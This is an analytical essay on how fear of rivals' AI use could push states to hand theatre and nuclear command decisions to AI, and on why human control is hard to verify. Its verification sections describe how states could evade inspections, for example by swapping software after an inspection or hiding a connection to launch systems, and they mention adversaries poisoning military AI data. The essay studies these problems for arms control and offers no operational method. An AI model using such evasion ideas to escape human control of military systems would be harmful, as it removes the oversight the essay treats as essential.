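# Security-Dilemma Spirals over AI in Military Command

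## The security dilemma and AI in command

A security dilemma arises when the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. Scholars of international relations have used the idea since the 1950s to explain how countries that do not want a war can still arm against each other and end up closer to one. More recently, they have applied it to artificial intelligence in military command, meaning decisions about where forces go, what they strike and when. A government cannot easily see whether people or machines make those decisions in a rival's military. If it suspects machines, it may hand more of its own decisions to AI to avoid falling behind. The rival, facing the same uncertainty, may do the same, and both may end up with less human control than either wanted.

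Delegation here means letting AI make command decisions, or shape them so strongly that human approval is absent or nominal. Human control means that a person makes these decisions, with the time, information and authority to decide otherwise. A state shows restraint when it keeps human control despite having the technology to delegate. In a delegation spiral, each side delegates more because it fears the other's delegation.

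### Where the idea comes from

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma". Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, started from groups that live side by side with no higher authority over them. Each has reason to fear attack or domination, so it gathers power to protect itself. Its neighbours then feel less secure and have to "prepare for the worst", which gives the first group more reason to fear them. Writing at the start of the nuclear age, Herz saw the standoff between two atomic powers as the extreme case of a predicament as old as human society.

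The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached a very similar idea in 1951 but traced the problem to the limits of what people can know of each other. He thought that leaders know their own intentions are peaceful and therefore cannot grasp how anyone could find them threatening (Booth and Wheeler 2008, *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*). He called this inability to enter into the other side's "counter-fear" the irreducible dilemma, and he saw no prospect of statesmen overcoming it. Herz disagreed and held that rivals could come to understand each other's fear (Wheeler 2008, *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*).

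*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the definition that later writers still quote, that much of what a state does to protect itself will "decrease the security of others". A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone else. But Britain between the world wars needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, and any navy of that size could also raid another country's coast or cut off its colonies. This was true whatever Britain intended, and good intentions could not have reassured other states for long because, as Jervis points out, leaders cannot bind their successors.

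Booth and Wheeler split the security dilemma into two decisions, how to interpret what a rival is doing and how to respond. In the case of AI in command, a government has to judge whether a rival's new software helps the rival's officers or replaces them, and then decide whether to match the software or offer reassurance. Misplaced suspicion can create hostility that neither side intended, but a state that wrongly trusts its rival can be left open to coercion.

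### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Fear is only one explanation of how conflicts grow. In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis contrasted it with a rival explanation, the deterrence model. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, compares the two.

In the spiral model, each side arms against the other out of fear, not aggressive aims. One government applies pressure because it believes this will improve the other's behaviour, but the other becomes frightened or angry, and more hostile. The first concludes that it was too mild and presses harder, and a minor quarrel can grow into a war. The remedy in this model is conciliation. The deterrence model describes the opposite mistake, which is to conciliate an aggressor. When a government makes concessions, the aggressor sees weakness and demands more.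 When the government finally stands firm, the aggressor does not believe the warning and goes too far.

In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, Glaser (1992) describes the adversary that the deterrence model assumes. It is highly expansionist, shares few interests with the defender, and knows that the defender only wants to keep what it has. It reads concessions as weakness and expects a state that yields on one issue to yield on others. Glaser warns against confusing this model with deterrence theory in general, which leaves these points largely open.

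If a government announces that officers will keep making its command decisions, the effect depends largely on what kind of rival it faces. The promise should calm a frightened rival that believes it, while a rush to automate would frighten that rival further. An aggressor may see a slower opponent and an opportunity. However, according to the handout, some aggressors do not know that they are aggressors, and firmness may be the more dangerous course with them.

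Another MIT OpenCourseWare handout uses "spiral model" only for conflicts driven by misperception, and calls spirals that stem from security competition itself "tragic". A delegation spiral could be either kind. A government might mistake a careful rival for a reckless one, or it might judge the odds correctly and still conclude that waiting is too dangerous.

### Two games

Jervis used two games to show when states can escape the dilemma. In each, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. The tables below apply his rankings to military command, where cooperating means keeping human control and defecting means delegating to AI. Each cell gives state A's ranking first, then state B's, with 1 as the best outcome and 4 as the worst.

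The Stag Hunt comes from Rousseau. Hunters who all stay at their posts will catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing.

| Stag Hunt | B keeps human control | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human control** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **A delegates** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player would most like to defect while the other cooperates.

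| Prisoner's Dilemma | B keeps human control | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human control** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

The tables differ only in which outcome each player ranks first and which second, but this determines whether A's best choice depends on B's. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, A does better by delegating whatever B does, so trusting B to show restraint would not stop A from delegating. Jervis notes that cooperation can be worthwhile if the game repeats indefinitely. In the Stag Hunt, A does best by matching B's choice, whether that is restraint or delegation. Economists call choices strategic complements when they become more attractive to one side the more the other side makes them. Each state in a Stag Hunt keeps its restraint if it trusts the other to do the same, so good evidence of each other's restraint could be enough to keep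 people in command on both sides.

Hunters who all prefer stag may still end up with rabbits. One may doubt that another understands the situation or can control his impulses, and voicing that doubt makes the others more likely to leave the hunt to chase a rabbit. Jervis puts most weight on how much a hunter would suffer if he were the only one left at his post. A man who will starve if he misses a meal is likely to chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and strongly trusts his companions. States that could survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does.

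Jervis also found this kind of ranking in a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to end up in the same position. The memorandum favoured building and did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

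The argument for a spiral of delegation to AI concerns states that would both prefer human control, so it is about a Stag Hunt. But governments do not always know which game they are in, and *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) formally models that uncertainty.

### From advice to delegation

Militaries already use AI for advice. More than 100,000 people use the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI platform for intelligence and targeting, according to an official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Such software sifts intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action for commanders. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not such advice.

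The next step is AI whose advice people always accept. An officer still approves each decision, but the approval is no longer a real check. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* cites reporting from Gaza that some targeting decisions took as little as 20 seconds and in practice consisted of confirming that the person was male. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned of the same time pressure. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, an essay from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, describes the comfort people take from a "human in the loop" as a false sense of security.

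Whether an officer has delegated a decision to the software depends on whether the officer had the time and information to refuse its recommendation. Frequent agreement does not prove delegation, since the software may be right.

Finally, AI can act alone, within limits that people set beforehand. According to *Losing the Loop*, a study from INSS at the US National Defense University, human judgment survives even then but moves into system design and policy. People no longer deliberate at the moment of action. Some of that deliberation is already lost at earlier stages, when officers choose among options that a machine has selected for them.

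How much the security dilemma matters depends on the level of command. Automation is well established at the tactical level. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, notes that rocket and missile attacks are so fast that the close defence of ships, bases and vehicles already requires it. These are narrow tasks, and a rival has little reason to fear a gun that shoots down its missiles near their target, though it may fear the forces that the gun protects.

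Theatre command means directing a whole campaign in a region. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* explains that commanders at this level are especially interested in AI because they have to combine a great deal of information quickly. Delegating decisions at this level would let machines influence where to attack and how far to escalate. Scharre worries that military forces could operate faster than their own political leaders can make decisions.

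Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, acknowledge that several nations have recently given assurances against handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, but doubt that every nuclear power would keep to them. They cite as a precedent the Soviet "dead hand", a system for retaliating even after an attack had killed the country's leaders, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

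*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that losing control at one level need not mean losing it at the level above. A navy, for example, can automate its missile defences without automating the admiral's decisions. The argument for a delegation spiral applies most strongly to theatre command, where AI advice is already spreading and decisions can widen a war.

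### The argument for a delegation spiral

Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if competitors "go to Terminators" while American machines only help people, and the Terminators decide faster, even if badly. Scharre, who quotes him, calls this a classic security dilemma. He prefers that term to "AI arms race", partly because AI research took only about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget in fiscal year 2020. Chinese and American scholars have imagined that the dilemma could lead to combat too fast for people to follow, which the Chinese call a battlefield "singularity" and the Americans call "hyperwar". CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, warned that handing control to machines at that point would endanger international stability, even if competition made it seem necessary.

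Work's question supposes that the rival really has delegated. The argument for a delegation spiral needs less than that. It needs only that the rival might have, and that nobody outside can tell. It has four premises:

1. No state can verify whether humans still control a rival's forces. Verification means checking, by evidence the other side cannot easily fake, that it does what it says.
2. A state therefore assumes that human control on the other side is absent. This is a worst-case assumption: acting as if the most dangerous possibility were certain, whatever its probability.
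3. The best reply to delegation is delegation.
4. That reply feeds the fear of the state that had kept human control, and it delegates too.

The conclusion is that unverifiable restraint defeats itself.

Suppose state B keeps its officers in charge and says so. State A cannot check this, so it plans for the case in which B is lying and hands part of its theatre command to AI. B's restraint has not reassured A, and it leaves B exposed to an opponent that may well decide faster than B's officers can. B therefore delegates as well, which makes A's initially false suspicion true.

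The steps depend on one another, so the spiral stops if any of them fails. A would not need to guess if it had reliable evidence that humans controlled B's forces. If A weighed probabilities, it might tolerate some doubt about B. If forces under human command could match faster, machine-led ones, A would have no reason to copy B even with proof that B had delegated command. B might also see A delegate and decide that its own officers were still safer.

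## Why human control is hard to verify

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could usually see the weapons they agreed to limit. Satellites photographed missile silos and submarines under construction, and each side could watch the other's missile tests. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that these methods do not help with AI. Programmers work indoors, where satellites cannot see them. Inspectors could not tell what a computer was doing unless they saw the code actually running on it, and a determined government could disguise that code's purpose. Lin concludes that limits on AI in nuclear command, or for any other military purpose, would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

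This is close to the strongest version of the first premise in the argument for a delegation spiral. It is largely right for theatre command but too strong for some other decisions, such as single drone strikes and nuclear launches, where outsiders could get at least partial evidence that a person decided.

### What inspectors would have to find

Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against an objective standard. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) illustrates this with the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked the same from outside but carried different warheads. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned only the SS-20. AI has no equivalent measurements. Researchers are learning to trace how neural networks reach their outputs, but their methods do not yet produce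 evidence that all experts in the field would accept.

Software can also change faster than inspectors can return. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) considers weapons that find, track and rank targets by themselves but wait for a person's "go" before they attack. Making such a weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a software switch, and Gubrud and Altmann judged it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon has no autonomous option. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) adds that even a clean inspection would prove little, since the owner could quickly load a different version of the software afterwards.

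Human control is harder to verify in a theatre headquarters because there may be no switch for inspectors to find. The same program can give the same recommendation to two commanders, one who studies it and one who approves it unread. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) lists four properties a system needs if people are to keep their authority over it. Staff must be able to reject an output without disrupting their work, and to trace which model, data and rules produced it. The system must send ambiguous or grave cases to a higher level of review, and must not let any output trigger the use of force by itself. Inspectors with full access could check all four properties and still not know whether the staff ever reject an output.

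In 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence. The proposal was meant to keep human approval from becoming a formality, but timing the delay cannot establish whether the operator used it to consider the decision.

The degree of delegation may also change once a war starts. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 podcast, the former State Department nuclear expert Chris McGuire held that a person must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but that officials would inevitably delegate some later ones. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, imagined a president who approves one broad option and leaves autonomous weapons already in the region to carry it out. The Soviet "dead hand", a similar system,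 operated only after someone had activated it during a nuclear crisis, according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. Someone inspecting it in peacetime could have found people in full control and learned little about what would happen in a war.

Governments would also have to agree on what the inspectors were looking for. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, given in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a person is "in the loop" if a weapon needs a human operator to select specific targets and authorise attacks on them. A person "on the loop" can only step in to stop the weapon. But Gubrud and Altmann pointed out the Pentagon left "selection" vague. The operator might have to pick out a target on a screen, or only have to say "Go" when the machine offers a single group of targets. Tan (2026),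 in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The nuclear powers' promises about human control differ. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The statement that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in 2024 mentions only the decision itself. AI that judges whether an attack is under way could therefore be covered by the first promise but not the second. Russia calls human control an important constraint but opposes putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define it.

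The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* proposes, as a minimum standard for nuclear decisions, that leaders know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions, and have the authority and time to disregard it. This standard is more useful to an inspector than "human in the loop", but much of it concerns what people know, which inspectors cannot learn by examining a computer.

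A government may not know whether humans are fully in control even in its own forces. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and that many other sensors and networks feed into them. An analyst might use a language model for a task unrelated to nuclear weapons. The result might then enter a broader assessment and reach a president who does not know that AI was involved. Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Without such disclosure, a leader may sincerely but wrongly promise that humans are in control.

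### The trade-off between transparency and security

A government might refuse to let inspectors in even if they could find out everything they wanted to know. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, see this as the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to be thorough enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

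In their model, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. In each period the secret effort succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the monitoring state detects it with probability τ. An agreement can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the value the agreement creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much more the other state gets if it arms successfully than if the agreement collapses. k is the cost of trying to arm, and δ is the weight states give to the next period. The left side is the reward at stake multiplied by the chance that cheating is detected, and the right side is the expected net gain from cheating.

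The inequality sets a minimum for τ, the level of inspection. A second condition sets a maximum, because more inspection can also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of inspection will satisfy both governments.

Delegation fits this model badly in ways that make agreement harder. Changing software is cheap and quick, so k is small and λ is large. The model assumes that everyone learns at once when a state has armed successfully, but a state that had handed decisions to AI could keep this secret until a war. Coe and Vaynman also assume that enough access would make detection certain, but even a complete view of a headquarters' computers might leave doubts about how much control its officers exercise.

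Historical cases suggest that weapons are easiest to limit when rivals can count them. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and usually stood in the open, where spies could count them. They never agreed to limit air forces, because countries could quickly convert civilian factories and aircraft to military use. Inspections might have solved this problem, but Britain feared they would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

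Command software is more like the aircraft than the warships. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states could verify an agreement not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. They expect such a project to be separate from civilian AI and the rest of the economy. Software that summarises reports and compares plans is not separate in this way.

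Iraq in the 1990s is the closest precedent for inspecting a command system. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived in them. His Special Security Office both concealed the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took the continuing obstruction as evidence that it had something to hide.

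To judge how far a commander relied on AI, inspectors at a military headquarters would want to know what data the software received, which targets it ranked highest, how long the staff took to respond and what they did when communications failed. An attacker would want to know the same things. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that opponents can corrupt the data behind military AI or craft inputs that mislead it, and knowing how the real system works would help them do both. Vaddi says that for the sentence that Biden and Xi affirmed to have any force, each side would have to understand how the other was integrating AI into its military, which both keep well hidden.

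Coe and Vaynman suggest one solution, a third party that would see everything and report only whether a state was complying. That works only if both governments trust the third party to be impartial and discreet, and here they would be trusting it with their war plans.

### Records of individual attacks

Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking after an attack whether a person had ordered it, instead of trying to verify that a weapon lacks autonomy. Their scheme covers remotely operated weapons such as armed drones.

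1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A computer turns this record into a hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters a single bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. A "glass box", whose hardware and software are open to all parties, stores the hash with the time of the order. A second box on the weapon stores the time of firing and a copy of the code from the first.
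4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes at intervals, while the state keeps the records.
5. When the organisation wants to examine an attack, it asks for the record and computes the hash again. A match shows that nobody has changed it.

Altmann would let months pass before the last step, so that the record would no longer help an enemy. The organisation could pick attacks to examine at random or follow up suspicions. It might notice that a force had reacted faster than people can, or that a swarm had split into more groups than its operators could plausibly control.

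Matching records would show that an order had left a registered console before the weapon fired, but Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave the order. A video might show a hand pressing a button every 20 seconds without showing whether the operator had understood any of the targets.

The complete system was still a concept in 2024. Armed forces already record their remote attacks, and hashing software is widely used, but Altmann wrote that the boxes needed development and testing and that the ways states might cheat needed systematic study.

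In principle, a headquarters could seal records of its decisions in the same way, including what the software recommended, what the commander changed and how long each decision took. A long history of revised plans would be fair evidence of human control. But a theatre commander's decisions show how the same forces are likely to fight next time, so records of them would keep their military value longer than the record of one drone strike. Gubrud and Altmann themselves thought matters of strategic concern might need stronger and more specific measures.

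### Guarantees built into chips

Sealed records show what a system has done, but a rival also wants to know what it is doing now and what it could do later. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace distinguishing permitted computations from prohibited ones, and calls for technology that monitors computations as they happen.

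The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposal to add a second processor to an AI chip. This processor could prove to outsiders how the chip behaves or restrict what it does. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that states might use flexHEGs to show each other that their drones require a human in the loop.

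In the simpler version, the device only provides evidence. Its owner could stop the reports at any time, for instance when a war starts, although Aarne and Petrie think the arrangement could last if both sides wanted it and could respond in kind. In the stronger version, the chip prevents violations of the rule. The owner might replace it with an unrestricted chip when war starts, and Aarne and Petrie do not claim to know how to prevent this. They also do not know whether anyone can turn arms control commitments into rules that a chip can check. They call the military use of the idea "quite speculative".

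Rivals would first have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each make a processor to the same specification, and that the device could lock if their outputs differed. Inspectors could also examine a random sample of finished devices. If they checked one in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices.

Even a device that both sides trusted could show only that a program waits for an approval signal, not that the person who sent the signal had thought about the decision.

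Cryptography might let a state prove something about its software without handing it over. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists this kind of "zero-knowledge" code review as a possible tool. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds that earlier work on such proofs does not keep the AI model's architecture private. Companies already guard that information closely, and a military would have more reason to. Both papers deal mainly with how states and companies develop and deploy AI, so even a successful method would not show how officers use it.

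### Exercises and witnesses

Foreign observers could learn more about how far officers defer to AI by watching them at work. Altmann points to two European precedents, the now defunct Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and the Vienna Document, which was still valid when he wrote. Both provided for observers at manoeuvres and for on-site inspections. He wants a ban on autonomous weapons to include similar obligations.

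At a command exercise, observers could see how large the staff was, how long it took to make decisions, whether it overruled the software and whether it could carry on without it. The hosts could stage all this, though officers who had stopped practising without AI might find that last skill hard to fake. Even an exercise that wasn't staged might not show how the staff would act in a war. The European rules also covered conventional troops and equipment, so governments would have to extend them to the software in a headquarters.

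States can also watch each other without permission. Gubrud and Altmann expect powerful autonomous weapons to need testing on a scale that is difficult to conceal. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* they argue that inspections and national intelligence should together reveal any violation large enough to pose a significant strategic threat. Their argument is plausible for drone swarms, but a military staff can test command software in simulations without moving any vehicles.

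People who work with the software may be the best source of evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes whistleblowers as probably a key part of verification and suggests interviews with staff. Both can test loosely defined commitments, such as a promise that officers will remain in charge, whereas technical methods often confirm only narrow claims about a model.

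But such sources are hard to arrange. The outside world discovered much of Iraq's hidden weapons work only because Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. Few governments would let foreigners question the officers who know their war plans. States may also agree to intrusive inspection powers and then leave them unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections" of suspected violators, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that no state had conducted one by 2021.

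### Nuclear launch

Launching a nuclear weapon is a much narrower act than commanding a theatre, and it depends on procedures and equipment that a government cannot change quickly. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* stresses that the existing command system is three generations old and cost billions of dollars, and that any suggestion of putting AI in charge would cause a public outcry. Congress has declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon also certifies the people who perform nuclear duties and, as Lin describes, continuously evaluates them.

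*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) proposes that AI used for early warning and launch should remain physically disconnected from the authority to launch. It also proposes that nuclear-armed states report regularly on the AI in their command systems to an international group of experts.

Inspectors can check whether two systems are connected more easily than they can check what a program does. At a given site, they could in principle confirm that nothing links the warning software to the launch controls, and so know that a person had to act before a missile left that site. But that person might act because a screen showed incoming missiles, and AI might have produced that warning. Inspectors also could not rule out that the owner had hidden a connection elsewhere or planned to add one in a crisis.

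The human steps already exist, but the physical separation Kimball wants is only a proposal. The nuclear powers have no agreed definitions or accountability mechanisms for keeping a human in the loop, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (September 2026).

### Where "unverifiable" goes too far

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence worded its view more cautiously than Lin. Altmann reports that it called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" and recommended work on ways to verify it.

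None of these methods could establish in advance that a rival's officers would keep making theatre command decisions in a war. That depends partly on how those officers would behave under pressures they have not yet faced, which their own government may not know either.

States have signed agreements without complete proof of compliance. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring does not have to be perfect, because a state that benefits from an agreement will keep it if the risk of detection is high enough. In the INF negotiations, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. It settled for intrusive inspections with access to only one production facility. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles.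 American officials understood that Moscow could still hide some violations.

An agreement on human control could follow the same approach, covering acts that leave a physical trace, such as a drone strike or a nuclear launch, but not the software in headquarters. It would offer no direct reassurance about theatre command, where the fear of delegation is strongest. There, a government would have to judge its rival from exercises, an occasional defector and how quickly the rival's forces react.

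## When states assume the worst about a rival

The second premise in the argument for a delegation spiral is that a government unsure who commands its rival's forces will assume that humans have already lost control of them. This is too strong as a general rule, because governments often take chances on rivals whose intentions are unclear. But a government can decide to delegate to AI without assuming that its rival has lost control.

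"Assuming the worst" can mean three things. A government may act on the most dangerous possibility without asking how likely it is. It may think the danger unlikely but fear the loss so much that it will not take the chance. Or it may overestimate how likely the danger is. An outsider who sees only the decision to delegate to AI cannot tell which of these led to it, yet the reason affects how the government responds to evidence. A government that ignores probabilities will not relax until it has proof, whereas one that weighs them might relax on partial evidence, such as sealed records or a well-observed exercise.

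### Possibility and probability

The idea that states plan for the worst belongs mainly to neorealism, Kenneth Waltz's theory that states compete for security because no higher authority protects them. Brooks argued in *Dueling Realisms* (1997) that the theory depends on a usually unnoticed assumption that states respond to "the mere possibility" of conflict, however unlikely it is.

Neorealists justify assuming the worst by pointing out that war can destroy a state, that no state can be certain of another's intentions, and that a state which neglects its own defence cannot count on anyone else to provide it. Brooks replied that these are good reasons for caution, but that a rational state can still consider how likely an attack is. Military preparation is expensive, so a government might sensibly do less of it when an attack is unlikely. In his view, most of neorealism's conclusions follow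 from its assumption that states are very fearful, not from the absence of a world government.

Brooks used the name "postclassical realism" for work in which states respond to the probability of conflict, which varies with technology, geography and economic pressures. He included Jervis's work in this category. States that respond to probability will sometimes accept a military risk now for a stronger economy later, as Brooks thought Britain did in the mid-1930s, the Soviet Union in the late 1980s and Ukraine in the 1990s.

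Waltz allowed for such cases. He claimed only that states that ignore the logic of the system should expect to suffer for it, not that every state follows it. Britain was at war with Germany by 1939, and Russia attacked Ukraine in 2014 and again, on a far larger scale, in 2022. So not all states assume the worst about a rival, but doing so may still be wise for some of them.

Brooks also asked what theory of decision making could produce worst-case behaviour. Under the usual theory, expected utility, a state multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the best total. Neorealist states seem to follow something closer to a rule called minimax, under which a state picks the option whose worst result does the least damage. Minimax does not require probability estimates.

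Another candidate explanation was prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. According to the theory, people exaggerate rare, dramatic dangers and will pay far more to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 10 percent to zero than from 20 percent to 10. A government that thought this way would highly value complete certainty about its rival's command system, but no inspection of the software can provide that certainty.

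### A worked example

Suppose a state has to decide whether to delegate part of its theatre command to AI. Four quantities matter:

- p is the probability that the rival has already delegated.
- c is the cost of delegating, including accidents and unwanted escalation as well as money.
- m is the gain from delegating alone, while the rival still relies on its officers.
- d is the loss from being the only one who has not delegated.

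If both sides keep human control, the state neither gains nor loses. If both delegate, neither has an advantage and each loses c.

| | Rival keeps human control (probability 1 − p) | Rival has delegated (probability p) |
|---|---|---|
| **State keeps human control** | 0 | −d |
| **State delegates** | m − c | −c |

On average, keeping human control yields −pd and delegating yields (1 − p)m − c. Delegating is therefore better when

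c < pd + (1 − p)m

As long as d is larger than m, this means the state should delegate once p rises above

(c − m)/(d − m)

If c = 4, m = 1 and d = 10, the threshold is 3/9, or one third. A state that sees a 10 percent chance that its rival has delegated expects to lose 1 by keeping its officers in charge and 3.1 by delegating, so it keeps them in charge. At 50 percent, the expected losses are 5 and 3.5, so it delegates. The numbers are invented, but they give the same ranking of outcomes as the Stag Hunt. If m were larger than c, the state would gain by delegating even against a rival it fully trusted, and the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

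A state that assumes the worst ignores p and compares only the most it could lose under each choice. That is 10 if it keeps human control and 4 if it delegates, so it delegates. It will do so whenever c is below d, even if p is one in a million. If p is 1 percent, the state loses about 3 on average by delegating, compared with 0.1 by keeping human control.

Lopsided losses can lead a state that does weigh the odds to act almost as if it assumed the worst. If d rises to 100, perhaps because the state thinks it would lose a whole war in the first few hours if it were slower, the threshold drops to about 3 percent. A government that put p at 5 percent would then delegate. Its critics would probably accuse it of worst-case thinking, although it had weighed the odds correctly. Unlike a government that ignored the odds, it would change its mind if good evidence brought p down to 2 percent. It would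 also change its mind if it found a way to survive being slower, since a d of 10 would put the threshold back at one third. Jervis's starving hunter is in the same position, and stored food would help him as much as more trustworthy companions would.

Governments that assume the worst about a rival also tend to overlook the worst that their own AI could do. The loss of 4 from delegating might be an average that combines an ordinary loss of 1 with a 3 percent chance that the state's own AI causes a disaster with a loss of 100. A government that applied minimax consistently would then compare a possible loss of 10 from being outpaced with a possible loss of 101 from delegating, and it would keep its officers in charge. It would delegate only if it thought being outpaced could be even more disastrous. The second premise therefore leads to delegation only when a government is much more pessimistic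 about the rival's conduct than about its own machines. Governments may well think this way, but they could be prudent without doing so.

The calculation also treats p as a fixed number, although the rival may be working out the same sum about this state.

### Can a state know what its rival intends?

John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, wrote in the 1990s that intentions are impossible to know "with 100 percent certainty", a line that Brooks quotes as typical of neorealism. In *War and International Politics*, Mearsheimer (2025) described politics as carrying an "ever-present possibility of violence". Even if both statements are true, a state could still be 95 percent sure that a particular rival was harmless. A state that wants to use such probabilities needs some way to estimate them.

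In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (International Security, 2015), the political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues that great powers cannot come close to that level of confidence. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they have reason to keep them secret. A country's political system is a poor guide, since Germany fought four other liberal great powers in the First World War. States also cannot learn much from each other's weapons, because great powers have many missions and need a mix of arms. Delegates to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not agree on which weapons were defensive. Aggressors try to look peaceful, while peaceful states may try to look aggressive to deter others. Even a correct judgment of a rival's intentions can become outdated when a new leader takes office.

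In *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), Rosato examines cases in which great powers supposedly trusted each other, since these seem to be the strongest evidence against his view. They include Britain and the United States between 1895 and 1906, and the United States and the Soviet Union at the end of the Cold War. He finds that the governments remained acutely uncertain about each other's intentions and competed for security as a result. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (2026), he goes further and concludes that great powers always face the security dilemma and almost always compete.

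Glaser has long disagreed, and was one of four scholars who replied to an earlier article by Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). In *Fear Factor* (Foreign Affairs, 2024), he argues that cooperation and even unilateral restraint can be a state's best option in an insecure world. His example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up most defences against each other's missiles. Such defences would have threatened each side's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Each government could see that it was safer without these defences, even without being sure of the other's intentions.

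Much of this dispute depends on how much confidence a state needs before it can relax its defenses. Rosato's evidence is strong against the claim that great powers have been certain of each other, but it is weaker support for the claim that uncertain states must plan for the worst. During the Anglo-American rapprochement, Britain brought home most of its warships from North American waters, partly because it was more worried about Germany. British leaders could do this without ruling out a war with the United States, as long as they thought it much less likely than a war with Germany.

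The argument also changes when it is applied to delegation instead of intentions. A frightened government might hand command to AI without planning to attack, and a ruler planning a war may want to make every decision himself. So p is different from the probability that the rival is hostile, and a government could be quite sure of one and have little idea of the other. Rosato's points about secrecy and sudden change still apply to command software.

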